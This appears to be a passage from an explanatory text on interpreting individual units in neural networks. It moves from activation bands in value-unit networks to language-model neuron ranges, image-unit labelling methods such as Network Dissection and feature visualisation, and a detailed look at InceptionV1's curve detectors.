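The textbook rule also requires the conclusion and the second part to be both plain or both negated. Berkeley explains that the network did not need this condition because the training set was restricted. But if the network ignores it, it should also accept "If A then B; A; therefore not B". The rule without this condition describes how the network handles the 576 arguments, and one would have to test other arguments to find out whether the network has learned modus ponens in general.

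### Longer labels in a mushroom network

The logic problems have few features, which helps keep the labels short. In *Of Mushrooms and Machine Learning*, Dawson and Medler (1996) trained a network with four hidden value units and one output unit to decide which mushrooms are edible. The data set has 8,124 descriptions of mushrooms from 23 species, each listing 21 features such as odour and gill size. The network learned to classify all of them correctly, and all four hidden units had distinct bands.

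Some bands still had a simple label. Two bands of unit 1 contain only mushrooms with a foul odour, which are poisonous. But the definite features of one band of unit 2 cover the gills, stalk, veil, rings, spores and habitat, and include conditions such as an odour of almond or anise if the mushroom has bruises. Dawson and Medler write that this level of detail was typical. Mushrooms of the same species share many features, and the unit may respond to only a few of them. The others would appear on the list anyway, so a long list describes the mushrooms in the band more than it describes the unit. The incoming weights would help to show which features the unit responds to.

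The network recognised most edible mushrooms by the absence of activity. Of the 4,208 edible mushrooms, 4,064 (97%) fell into the near-zero band of all four hidden units, because most of the units detected signs of poison. The other 144 activated unit 2, but so did many poisonous mushrooms. One band of unit 2 contained both poisonous mushrooms with foul or musty odours and edible ones that smelled of almond or anise. To separate the edible mushrooms from the poisonous ones, the network also used unit 0, which was highly active for certain edible mushrooms.

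### Whether a band is a symbol

Smolensky called the activations of single units "subsymbols", because it takes many of them to represent what a conventional program represents with one symbol. Berkeley thought the logic network weakened this contrast. Each dot in the plot of unit 8 stands for a particular connective, so it is a symbol by the definition of Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon, who count any pattern that can "designate or denote". It does not meet the stricter definition of David Touretzky and Dean Pomerleau, who also require that symbols can combine into larger structures. Berkeley did not choose between the definitions, but he saw a prima facie case that connectionist networks are symbolic systems. Dawson, Medler and Berkeley (1997) had argued more cautiously, in *PDP networks can provide models that are not mere implementations of classical theories*, that a network can look very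 much like a classical system of rules and symbols inside and still provide a theory of thinking that is more than an implementation of such a system.

Unit 8 counts against the claim that concepts of the task exist only as patterns across units. People consciously use the concept "or" in logic, and this unit distinguishes it from the other connectives without error. But two input units already encode the connective, so unit 8 only had to translate a two-digit code into three levels of activation. Hinton's family network, by contrast, had to learn nationality from the facts. Band C of unit 3 is a better example of something learned, because the unit has to compare letters in different parts of the argument.

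Piercey and Dawson (1999), in *Coarse Coding in Value Unit Networks*, replied to Berkeley with a version of Hinton's family problem. Their network answers 312 questions, 52 about each of six families with identical trees. It has 21 input units, six hidden value units and nine output value units. Unlike Hinton, they gave each person a code with separate digits for family, sex and generation, so the input already contained these features.

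Two of the hidden units separate the families. Unit 0 has six bands of 52 questions, one band for each family. The bands of the other four units mostly pick out sets of people or relationships. The question "Who is Victoria's father?" falls into the following bands:

| Hidden unit | Questions in the band | What they have in common |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 156 | the relationship is neither aunt nor uncle |
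| 2 | 12 | they ask for the mother or father of the person in Victoria's position |
| 3 | 36 | they ask for certain parents, wives or husbands |
| 5 | 156 | the answer is male |

No single band identifies Victoria's father, but his is the only position in the family tree that fits all four. Piercey and Dawson describe this as coarse coding. In this case, the bands of units 2 and 5 would have been enough. If the question is about Victoria's mother instead, only unit 5's activation falls in a different band.

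Piercey and Dawson also argue that the family units do not work as separate symbols. One band of unit 4 contains only questions about family 5, but they say that without unit 0 the network could not produce the right family code in its output. Unit 0 also seems to need unit 4, even though a researcher can read the family from unit 0's bands without error. Those bands correspond, in order, to families 3, 1, 2, 5, 6 and 4. The last digit of the family code is 1 for the first, second and fourth bands and 0 for the rest. If the bands are in order of activation, as they are in the logic network, unit 0 cannot produce this digit by itself. An output value unit is active only within one continuous range of sums, so it cannot be on for the first, second and fourth bands and off for the third.

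A band's meaning to a researcher can therefore differ from its effect on the output. In unit 8 of the logic network, the bands for "or" and "if…then" are only 0.08 apart, while "not both…and" is 0.71 above the nearer of them. The first two would have almost the same effect on an output unit if the outgoing weight were 1, but their effects could be very different if it were 10. The plot alone does not show whether the network uses unit 8 to detect three connectives or mainly one.

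Piercey and Dawson conclude that Berkeley considered only what the bands represent and ignored how the network combines them. Smolensky's distinction depends on both. A network combines its activations by adding numbers, whereas a classical program rearranges symbols, and this is a good reason not to call the bands symbols. It does not make the bands' labels wrong. Piercey and Dawson describe the subsymbolic view as the claim that a single unit's activation can't be understood without the others. Their "male" band is a counterexample to that claim, but the claim is stronger than Smolensky's own view.

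### Bands without the bell curve

Berkeley writes that the method is designed specifically for value units. Dawson and Medler report that the 1995 study did not find that bands were typical of networks with the usual S-shaped function. The bands may therefore come from the value units' bell-shaped function and reveal little about networks in general.

The bell curve probably explains the large band near zero. Any sum far from μ, above or below, gives an activation close to 0, so very different inputs end up together. The curve also merges pairs of sums on opposite sides of μ, as it did with −1 and 1 in the worked example. But it cannot create a band at 0.6 from evenly spread sums, because they would leave no gap around 0.6. A band there requires the sums themselves to cluster, which depends on the weights and inputs. Plotting the weighted sums before the activation function, an option Gunay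 describes, would show whether they cluster.

S-shaped units can also have intermediate bands when a task requires them. In a 1986 example from Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, two on-off input units feed a single S-shaped hidden unit, and four output units each have to recognise one of the four input patterns. The hidden unit is the only path to the output, so it has to give each pattern a different activation, and its activations settled at about 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1. This shows that such a unit can use several levels, but not that units in larger networks usually do. A network with many hidden units can spread the same information across them, so it has less need for several levels in one unit.

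### Activation ranges in language models

Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, found something similar in language models, which do not use value units. They studied BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-3B on texts with known classes, such as news articles about world affairs, sport, business or science and technology. They recorded a neuron's activation for every text and plotted a separate distribution for each class. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things, but Haider and colleagues propose that each class tends to occupy its own part of such a neuron's activation range.

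For example, typical science and technology articles produced activations near the middle of one Llama neuron's range for that class. Articles near the upper end also concerned business, such as one about the price of wireless subscriptions. Articles near the lower end had elements of sport or world news, such as one about genes and marathon running. Haider and colleagues used another language model to identify these themes. They gave it the class labels and each text's position in the range, which may have made a neat pattern easier to find.

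Their neurons also differ from the hidden units of the earlier networks. Each is one number in the list that a layer, usually the second-to-last, passes on for each token. Because they are not hidden units of an MLP, there is less reason to expect a privileged basis.

The main difference from the 1995 method is the order of the steps. Berkeley and his colleagues first found gaps in the activations and then looked for what the inputs in each band had in common. Haider and colleagues start with the classes. For each class, they define a range as the mean activation plus or minus 2.5 standard deviations. Every class therefore has a range in every neuron, even if the neuron doesn't distinguish the classes at all. The activation distributions are also smooth and close to normal, with no gaps.

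Two ranges of this kind can overlap heavily. If two classes have the same standard deviation and their means are two standard deviations apart, about 69% of one class's activations fall inside the other's range. The ranges stop overlapping only when the means are more than five standard deviations apart. In unit 8 of the logic network, by contrast, no argument falls into the wrong band.

Haider and colleagues measured the overlap for every pair of classes. The first number in each cell is the share of comparisons with an overlap below 25%, and the second is the share with an overlap above 75%.

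| Model | News topics (4 classes) | Emotions | Encyclopedia topics (14 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 52% / 13% | 56% / 12% | 86% / 4% |
| GPT-2 | 23% / 24% | 22% / 26% | 67% / 9% |
| Llama | 18% / 28% | 4% / 42% | 27% / 24% |

The abstract describes the overlap as minimal, which fits BERT on encyclopedia topics but not Llama on emotions. Separation was weakest in Llama, the only one of the three models not trained further on these classes. That training may have caused some of the separation in the other two, since it rewards a model for keeping the classes apart near the output. Haider and colleagues acknowledge that the distributions partly overlap and that their method cannot fully separate the concepts in a neuron. They also found more overlap in the early layers of GPT-2. By contrast, *Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons* (2025) describes a neuron's categories as overlapping across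 the segments of its activation range, rather than each having its own segment.

Haider and colleagues tested whether the ranges affect the output, which a density plot alone cannot show. To erase a class, they set a neuron to zero only when its activation fell inside the range for that class, and compared this with setting it to zero for every text (full ablation). They did this to 50% of the neurons in a layer of GPT-2. On news topics, accuracy on the target class fell by 85 percentage points with ranges and 87 with full ablation. Accuracy on the other classes fell by 6 points with ranges and 16 with full ablation. In Llama, where they changed 30% of the neurons, accuracy on the other classes fell by 48 points with ranges and 66 with full ablation, so even the narrower intervention did a great deal of damage.

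Some of this advantage is expected, because the range method leaves many activations unchanged. Testing equally wide ranges in other positions would show how much of the advantage depends on choosing the right part of the scale. The method also changes a third or a half of the layer at once, so the results are evidence about the joint effect of many neurons and don't establish that the network uses the separate ranges of any single neuron.

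## Labelling units in image networks

The labels in the logic network could be exact because fourteen on-off inputs describe each argument completely. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers, and a list of the pixel values that a group of photographs shares would be uninformative. Researchers therefore label a unit in an image network by collecting the images that activate it most, generating an image that activates it, or comparing the places where it is active with image regions that people have labelled.

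### The strongest images

A researcher can find the images that activate a unit most strongly by running a large set of photographs through the network and sorting them by the unit's activation. In a convolutional network, a unit has an activation at every position of its grid, so the researcher can also cut out the patch of each image that activated the unit most.

Some of the best-known units detect things that their networks were never trained to recognise. In *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* (2011), Le and colleagues trained a network on random frames from YouTube videos, without any labels. They reported units that detected faces, human bodies and cat faces, despite changes in size and some turning of the head. Rosenberg had worried that NETtalk's output code might have shaped its hidden layer. That cannot explain these units, because training never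 used the categories "face" or "cat".

In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) trained a network to name the scene in a photograph, such as a bedroom, and found hidden units that responded to objects. They took the 60 images that activated a unit most strongly and asked people to describe the patches the unit responded to. If more than 75% of the patches fitted one description, they counted the unit as a detector. One unit counted as a lamp detector because 84% of its patches fitted that description.

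A unit that responds to lamps in a scene network does not contradict Smolensky's conceptual-level claim, because the concepts of the task are scenes, and a lamp is a finer feature that helps tell a bedroom from a kitchen. A unit for bedrooms would have been a more serious counterexample.

### Generating an image

The strongest images of a unit may have several things in common. If they all show dogs, the unit could be responding to fur, to eyes or to the grass behind the dogs. Feature visualisation tries to separate these by building an image from scratch. It uses the same calculation as training, but keeps the weights fixed and changes the picture. Starting from random noise, the program works out how much the unit's activation would rise if each pixel changed slightly, moves every pixel a small step in that direction and repeats. In general form it looks for the image x that maximises

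a(x) − λR(x)

where a(x) is the unit's activation, often added up over all positions of the channel, R(x) is a penalty for looking unnatural and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Without the penalty, the result is mostly fine-grained noise that excites the unit but resembles nothing in a photograph. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert compare the remedies in *Feature Visualization* (2017). One is to penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, although this also suppresses real edges. Another is to shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that still excite the unit after these changes remain. A third is to search only among pictures that a second, generative network can produce. This gives the most realistic images, but makes it hard to know which parts come from the unit and which from the generator.

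A single generated image can also suggest too narrow a label. For one unit of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, the method produced something like the top of a dog's head, with two eyes and downward curves. Olah and his co-authors then generated several images together, adding a term to the objective that rewards differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes and one had upward curves, which suggested that the unit responds mainly to the texture of fur. Real photographs broadly confirmed this, and one that activated the unit showed a spoon with a similar colour and texture.

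### Network Dissection

Both of these methods leave a person to decide what the pictures show. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated this decision. They combined several collections of images into a data set called Broden, in which people have marked the pixels that belong to scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials and textures. A program added the names of colours. The method treats each unit as if its job were to mark the pixels of one concept, and scores how well it does so:

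1. Run every image through the network and record the unit's activation at each position of its grid.
2. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of these activations exceed.
3. Enlarge each grid to the size of the image and mark the pixels where the activation reaches the threshold. These pixels form the unit's mask, M.
4. For each concept, compare the mask with the labelled pixels, L, using the intersection over union:

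IoU = Σ|M ∩ L| / Σ|M ∪ L|

The score is the number of pixels in both the mask and the labelled region, divided by the number in at least one of them. Both numbers are totals over all images that have labels of the same category as the concept. A unit counts as a detector if its highest score for any concept exceeds 0.04, and it takes the label of that concept.

Suppose that a unit's mask covers 50,000 pixels across these images, lamps cover 30,000, and 10,000 pixels are in both. The union is 50,000 + 30,000 − 10,000 = 70,000 pixels, so the score is 10,000/70,000, or about 0.14. This is above the cut-off of 0.04, so the unit counts as a lamp detector. But it would still count with an overlap of only 3,100 pixels, since 3,100/76,900 is just above 0.04, and about 94% of its mask would then lie on something other than a lamp. Bau and colleagues report that changing the cut-off changes the number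 of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. This supports comparisons between networks, but it doesn't show that the label of any one unit is reliable.

The threshold also limits which concepts a unit can detect. If a mask covers 0.5% of the pixels and a concept covers 20%, the score cannot exceed 0.5/20 = 0.025, even if the whole mask lies on the concept. Like the strongest images, the mask leaves out almost all of the unit's activation range.

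To check the labels, Bau and colleagues showed people 15 images for each unit of AlexNet, an early deep network with five convolutional layers, trained on scenes. They highlighted the patches that activated the unit most strongly and asked the raters whether a given phrase described most of those patches. The second column of the table gives the number of units for which raters agreed with a label that people had written earlier. The other two columns give the share of those units for which raters accepted each kind of label.

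| Layer | Units with an agreed human label | Human label accepted by a second group | Network Dissection label accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 (59%) | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 (49%) | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 (64%) | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 (67%) | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 (76%) | 91% | 71% |

The automatic labels are worst in the first layer, where Broden's colours and textures often don't match what people see. Broden has no entry for curves, so a curve detector can only be labelled as something else. In the fourth layer, the method labelled a unit "crosswalk" when a person had described it as "horizontal lines". Colours and textures dominate the labels of the first two layers, and more objects and parts appear in the fifth.

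To compare networks, Bau and colleagues counted the distinct concepts that had at least one detector in the last convolutional layer. Among four well-known designs, ResNet had the most, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet, and networks trained on scenes had more than networks trained on single objects. A layer with more units has more chances to add to this count, because it isn't a share of units. When Bau and colleagues widened AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 units, and simplified the layers after it, the number of concepts rose, but it rose little more with 1,024 or 2,048 units. The ranking therefore doesn't show that a typical unit of ResNet is easier to label than a typical unit of AlexNet.

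The training task affects which labels appear. An AlexNet trained to colour black-and-white photographs had almost no units for colours, presumably because its input had no colour.

### Units for people and ideas

Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, found more abstract units in CLIP, an OpenAI network that learned to match images with their captions. These units, in the part of CLIP that processes images, respond to a person or an idea in photographs, drawings and written words. According to a summary of the article, the first one the team discovered, a unit for Spider-Man, is active for pictures of the character and for the word "spider". Other units respond to public figures, emotions or regions of the world. Goh and colleagues compared them to cells in the human brain that respond to a particular person in different kinds of picture.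 *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text Only Transformers* (Schwettmann, 2023) reports units of this type in language models that had learned from text alone before researchers connected them to images.

The Spider-Man unit poses a harder problem for the conceptual-level claim than the lamp unit does, because Spider-Man is a concept that people use and captions name. No colour, shape or other visual feature connects a photograph of an actor in costume with a printed word. But the unit also responds to "spider", which suggests that its meaning is wider than the character.

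For some units, Goh and colleagues looked beyond the images that produced the strongest activations. They labelled more than 1,500 images by hand to plot how the probability of each category changes with a unit's activation. For some units, the probabilities change abruptly between medium and strong activations. Negative activations, which the activation function then removes, often have an interpretation too. These patterns are a looser version of the bands in value units, and they mean that a label based on a unit's strongest activations may not fit its medium ones.

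### When measures of selectivity disagree

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, tested whether units with convincing labels are good detectors. They used an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories. For the 721,536 photographs that the network classified correctly, they recorded the activations of 5,210 units in its last three hidden layers, then measured each unit's selectivity in several ways. Their main example is a unit in the sixth layer that seems to detect Monarch butterflies.

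| Measure | How it works | Butterfly unit |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | share of the 60 strongest images that belong to one class | 0.98 |
| Class-conditional mean activity selectivity (CCMAS) | (μ₁ − μ₂)/(μ₁ + μ₂), where μ₁ is the mean activation for the class and μ₂ the mean for all other images | 0.92 |
| Recall | share of all images of the class that are among the 60 strongest | 0.05 |
| Maximum informedness | highest value of recall + specificity − 1 at any threshold, where specificity is the share of other images below the threshold | 0.82 |

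Of the 60 images that activate the unit most strongly, 59 show Monarch butterflies, so its precision is high and it counts as a butterfly detector by Zhou's criterion. But the set contains 1,241 Monarchs, and a threshold that admits only the top 60 images misses 1,182 of them, or 95%. Seventy-two of the missed images do not activate the unit at all.

CCMAS is misleading for a different reason. The Monarch images have a mean activation of about 39, so a score of 0.92 implies a mean of about 1.6 for all other images. That mean is low because nearly 600,000 images give an activation of exactly zero. But there are so many other images that even the small minority with high activations outnumbers the Monarchs. More than 99% of the images above the threshold with the best informedness showed something other than a Monarch. High scores are also common, with 1,487 of the 2,239 units in the seventh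 layer having a CCMAS above 0.9.

The figure of 99% is high partly because Monarchs make up only about one in 580 of the images. Most people would call a detector good if it caught 90% of the Monarchs and wrongly accepted just 1% of the other images. But it would accept about 7,200 wrong images and 1,100 right ones, so 87% of its choices would be wrong. The lowest figure for any unit in the study was higher still, at 96%. Gale and colleagues also counted how many images of a class activate a unit more strongly than every image of any other class. For the best unit, only 8% of the Monarch images did.

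Gale and colleagues conclude that the butterfly unit responds to unknown features that are more common in Monarchs than in other categories, which is what Smolensky's view would predict. They contrast this finding with earlier work by Bowers and others on small recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step and feed their own activations back in. Some of those networks had units that were perfectly selective for one letter or word, but only when the network had to remember several words at once. Distributed patterns get mixed up in that situation, as the red square and the blue circle did. AlexNet has to name only one object at a time, so it may not need such units, although Gale and colleagues note that its much larger size could also explain the difference.

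Gale and colleagues also examined three units that Network Dissection had identified as the best bus detectors in more recent networks. On average, buses activated these units more than other images did, but none of the units reached Zhou's 75%, and for one of them, none of the 60 images that activated it most belonged to the class in question. Network Dissection scores pixels, while Gale and colleagues score whole photographs by their official category, so a street scene with a bus in the background can count as a success under the first method and an error under the second.

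In a separate experiment, Gale and colleagues showed people panels of 100 images generated for a unit and asked whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. In AlexNet's fifth layer, at least 80% of the participants said yes for only 4.3% of the units. Bau and colleagues found a much higher figure, 76%, in the same layer of a network with the same design, but their raters saw patches of real photographs, only had to accept or reject a phrase, and could accept a texture or a colour. Gale and colleagues' test also misses many units whose meaning is certain. Each unit in the output layer stands for an object by design, yet only 59% of those units passed, which is still far more than the 4.3% in the fifth layer.

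### Predicting a unit's response

A good label should help people predict how a unit will respond to a new image. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski and colleagues showed people images that strongly activate a unit and asked which of two new images would activate it more. People were right 82% of the time with generated images, compared with 50% for guessing. With real photographs they were more accurate, faster and more confident. It is harder to predict which part of an image matters. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann and colleagues asked people to predict how covering part of an image would change a unit's activation. People were right 68% of the time with generated images and 60% with no images. The generated images, which were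 meant to isolate what activates a unit, therefore helped only a little, and no more than simpler alternatives did.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, used the two-image test to check whether units are easier to understand in larger and newer networks. Larger networks could reasonably be expected to do better, because they have more units available for separate features. The researchers tested 767 randomly chosen units from nine networks. The networks ranged in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and their training sets ranged from one million images to 400 million. In each trial, a participant saw nine images that activate the unit strongly and nine that activate it weakly, then chose between two new photographs. About 30 people judged each unit.

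With real photographs as examples, people were right about 80% of the time for every network. No network's units were easier to predict than those of GoogLeNet, the smallest, and units in the most recent designs were slightly harder. In this test, the two photographs people chose between came from the extremes of the unit's activation range. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated it on two networks with less extreme photographs. Performance already fell sharply when the strongly activating image came from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, and with generated examples it was then close to chance. The units' activations had a single peak that tapered off smoothly, so the harder images did not belong to a separate mode of response. People had learned from the examples which images activate a unit most strongly, but little about how it responds to others.

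The test also cannot show that a unit has only one meaning. If a unit responds to both cats and cars, its nine strong examples may include both, and a participant who sees a new picture of a car will choose correctly.

Human tests are expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000, and in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) participants needed 25 minutes on average to judge just two features of an image model. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), replaced the participants with a program that measures how similar two images look. For each of the two new images, the program subtracts its average similarity to the weak examples from its average similarity to the strong ones. If the results are Δ₊ for the image that really activates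 the unit and Δ₋ for the other, the estimated probability of a right choice is

p = σ(α(Δ₊ − Δ₋))

where σ is the S-shaped function and α is a constant that they fitted to a small part of the human data. A unit's score is the average of p over 20 trials. The scores had a correlation of 0.80 with the human results for single units, almost the highest value that the noise in those results allows. They also predicted which untested units people would find easy or hard.

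The team used this program to score more than 70 million units in 835 networks. Networks that classified images more accurately tended to have lower scores, so the pattern among the nine networks probably didn't result from which networks were selected. But the program has the same limits as the test, and a high score means only that a unit's most extreme images resemble one another.

Later work has questioned the comparison between networks. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, repeated the human test but replaced the strong examples with images from the middle of the unit's range, which contain almost no information about it. People were still right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, ViT-B/32, rather than the expected 50%, because they could rule out the image that resembled the weak examples. ResNet-50 had seemed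 easier, with 83% against 80%, but the transformer's score was further above its baseline, by 27 points compared with 23 for ResNet-50.

*Beyond Top Activations* (2025) compares five leading methods for labelling units in image networks, using a crowdsourced test. Linear Explanations, which describes a unit as a weighted sum of several concepts, clearly performed best. If the most accurate description of a unit usually needs several concepts, single-concept labels such as "lamp" or "bus" are simplifications even when they are roughly right.

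In their main experiment, Colin and colleagues tested directions in six vision transformers instead of single units. They found these directions with sparse autoencoders, which are second networks trained to re-describe a layer with a few active elements at a time. Participants saw examples of what activates a direction, then clicked where they expected it to be active in a new image. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the median score was 86 for a transformer trained on labelled images and between 71 and 80 for four general-purpose models, whose training did not rely on such labels. The models' accuracy at classifying images did not predict their scores, but with only six models a moderate correlation, positive or negative, would be hard to detect. Participants asked to describe the directions in words were most confident about those of DINOv2, the model whose directions they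 were worst at locating.

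## Curve detectors: one kind of unit examined in full

The tests of image units described so far mostly apply one measure to many units. A team at OpenAI instead applied many methods to ten units of InceptionV1, the image classifier also known as GoogLeNet. The work took months, though they had expected it to take a week. The ten units are channels in an early layer called 3b, and each seems to respond to curved lines and boundaries at one orientation. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) gives the radius of these curves as about 60 pixels.

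The team chose curves because they are only a little more complex than edges, which nearly everyone agrees networks detect. Curves are also easy to draw, so a researcher can vary them one property at a time. And since layer 3b is close to the input, the team could trace the weights back to the pixels. InceptionV1 developed curve detectors even though it was trained only to name the object in a photograph.

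### Four claims about the units

To say that a unit "detects curves" can mean several things, and the team separates four of them:

- **Causality:** the unit responds to curves themselves, and not to something that often occurs with them.
- **Generality:** it responds to curves of many sizes, whatever their colour, brightness or texture.
- **Purity:** it has no meaningful second function.
- **Family:** together, the curve units cover all orientations.

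A unit that detects clock faces could pass for a curve detector on casual inspection, because clocks have curved rims, but it would fail on causality. The purity claim is the hardest to test, because testing it means showing that something is absent. It also allows for weak responses to edges and angles, which the team regards as a natural result of how the network detects curves. Judging whether that allowance is fair requires knowing how the network detects curves, which means examining the weights as well as the activations.

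### The evidence for unit 3b:379

The team did its most laborious tests on channel 379 of the layer, written 3b:379. They began with feature visualisation, and the generated images always showed curves, even when the program rewarded differences between the images. This is causal evidence, since the program adds only what raises the activation. The images also had short lines at right angles to the curve, like the teeth of a comb, which the team could not fully explain. The network may have learned this preference from wheels with spokes and clocks with marks around the rim.

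The team next looked at the unit's whole activation range. Before the ReLU removes negative values, the weighted sum averages about −200, and it is above zero in just 11% of cases. The positive values follow an exponential distribution, in which each further step up the scale makes an activation rarer by the same factor. Photographs picked at random from different parts of the range show a gradual change:

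| Weighted sum | Typical photographs |
|---|---|
| Strongly positive | curves that resemble the generated images |
| Weakly positive | imperfect curves, such as ones that are too flat or slightly turned |
| Near zero | straight lines, images with no arcs, and some curves about 45° from the preferred orientation |
| Strongly negative | curves more than 45° from the preferred orientation |

Many of the photographs that activated the unit most strongly showed clocks. To find out which part of a photograph was responsible, the team used attribution, which splits the unit's sum into the contribution (activation times weight) of each unit in the previous layer, 3a. An image generated from these contributions highlighted the curves in the photograph. The calculation is almost exact, though Olah and colleagues note that it ignores one ReLU between the two layers. But the largest contributions come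 from units that the team had already labelled as lines and simpler curves, so the conclusion depends on those labels being correct.

Nick Cammarata, a member of the team, also sorted over 800 images by hand into four groups without seeing their activations. He took a fixed number of images from each interval of 100 on the activation scale. "Curves" had an orientation similar to that in the generated image and crossed most of the picture. "Imperfect curves" had at least one clear defect, "opposing curves" differed from that orientation by more than 45°, and "unrelated" images had no curve. The groups separated well by activation, and "curves" had the highest activations.

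Some of the images that activated the unit were in neither of the first two groups. Attribution suggested that many of them contained faint curves that Cammarata had missed, partly because looking at hundreds of curves had given him afterimages. The team concluded that the unit was better than a person at finding curves in these cases. That is possible, but attribution images are built from line and curve units, so they may make a curve look more obvious than it is. Having a second person sort the same images would have been a more independent check.

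In the next test, the team took photographs that activate one of the curve units, rotated them step by step and recorded the response of every unit in the family. Each unit's activation rose and fell smoothly around its preferred orientation, and as one unit faded the next became active. This is strong evidence that the units respond to rotated versions of the same thing.

Finally, the team drew curves of their own, varying the orientation and the radius. Some of these drawings produced activations 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs. Such extreme values are much less rare in an exponential distribution than in a bell-shaped one, because its tail is longer. If 11% of cases are active and their activations are exactly exponential, about two cases in a million would be that strong. The drawings still activate the unit very strongly, and they contain no clocks, wheels or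 other objects that could explain the response.

Filling in the shapes or changing their colour made little difference. The unit also responded to angles, but less strongly, and mainly when one arm lined up with part of the preferred curve. When the team rounded off the corner in steps, the strongest activation rose with each step. This supports the team's view that the response to angles is a weaker form of the response to curves, not a separate function.

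### Weak activations and the 55% figure

The hand-sorted images overstate how well the unit detects curves, because Cammarata took as many from the rare strong activations as from the common weak ones. In ordinary photographs, the unit is usually inactive, and most of its activations are weak. Most of these weak activations do not come from clear curves. Most of the images that Cammarata would have called curves also produce a weak activation or none. The Monarch butterfly unit in AlexNet had the same two problems.

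The team attributes this partly to labelling errors, which a rough calculation shows could matter. The unit is inactive in about 89,000 of 100,000 cases. If a person wrongly sees a curve in 1% of those, the unit will appear to have missed 890 curves. If activations follow an exponential distribution, only about 550 cases would exceed three times the average for active cases. A small error rate could therefore create more false misses than there are strong responses. For this reason the team did not publish figures for precision and recall.

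Instead, they weighted each activation by its contribution to the unit's average output (its "expected value"):

contribution of activation a = a × p(a)

where p(a) is how often that activation occurs. Inactive cases count for nothing, and an activation of 200 counts twice as much as one of 100. With an exponential distribution, the activations above three times the average make up 5% of active cases but 20% of the total output. On this measure, curves and imperfect curves together account for 55% of the unit's output.

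The weighting is reasonable, because a stronger activation has a larger effect on the next layer. But it only addresses the objection that most activations aren't responses to curves. It doesn't account for missed curves, because a curve that leaves the unit inactive contributes zero, so a unit that missed 99% of all curves and responded to nothing else would score 100%.

The team attributes the other 45% to labelling errors and to noisy images that activate the unit by mistake, but they did not measure how much each explains. The 55% also includes imperfect curves, some of which could equally count as another shape. The figure shows that the unit responds mainly to curves, but it is weak evidence that the unit responds only to curves. The drawn shapes and the weights are better evidence for that.

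### Reading the detector from its weights

In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues worked out how InceptionV1 computes these responses. According to the philosopher Marcin Rabiza's *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024), they displayed the weights leading into each unit, labelled the earlier units and grouped them into families. The first layers contain Gabor filters, which each respond to light and dark stripes or edges at one orientation. Later units combine these into rough lines, then into better lines and simple curves, and finally into the curve units of 3b.

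In the last step, a unit in 3b receives input from a 5 × 5 grid of positions, so 25 weights connect it to each earlier unit. Olah and colleagues show these weights for an early curve unit and a 3b unit with the same orientation. The large positive weights form a curve across the grid, so the 3b unit becomes active when the earlier unit detects pieces of a curve at those positions.

Suppose, for simplicity, that five positions along an arc have a weight of 1, the others have a weight of 0, and the unit's constant is −3. If the earlier unit has an activation of 1 at all five positions, the sum is 5 − 3 = 2 and the 3b unit turns on. If only a fragment of the curve is present, and the earlier unit is active at just three of the positions, the sum is 3 − 3 = 0 and the 3b unit stays off.

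The 3b units are also more selective than the units they are built from. Curve units in the two layers before 3b also respond weakly to curves turned by 180°, which the team calls an echo, but the 3b units have no echoes. Their outputs feed units for circles, spirals and three-dimensional shapes in the next layer, as one would expect if the network uses the 3b units as curve detectors.

Cammarata and colleagues then tested their explanation by building curve detectors by hand. They started with a blank network, set its weights according to the scheme they had found, and showed drawn curves to both this network and the trained one. The handmade units behaved much like the trained ones over a range of radii and orientations. Rabiza takes this as a sign that their analysis of the circuit was correct.

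The working handmade detectors are stronger evidence than a label that fits the activations, because a wrong account of the weights would probably not have produced them. But they show only that the weights Olah and colleagues understood are enough to detect curves. The trained units also have many small weights whose role Olah and colleagues do not understand, and they accept that the units could have a rare second function. Tests with drawn curves would not reveal such a function. A harder test would be to replace the trained units in InceptionV1 with the handmade ones and measure how well the network still classifies photographs.

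A similar sequence occurs in a vision transformer, a different kind of network. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) traces a feature for the upper half of a curve through the model's layers. Line detectors combine into a simple curve detector, which then combines with other line detectors to form the more complex one.

### Tiny changes and missing orientations

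The drawn curves also exposed a weakness in the generality claim, because barely visible changes in orientation or radius sometimes moved the activation by several standard deviations. The label "curve at this orientation" predicts the unit's typical response well but can be badly wrong about a particular curve. The team found the same fragility in edge detectors near the input, and suspected that changing single pixels freely would produce worse failures.

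The family claim also needs qualifying, because the ten units' responses, plotted around a full circle, left two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom. The team thought that other units, which respond to curves in two very different orientations, helped to fill these gaps.

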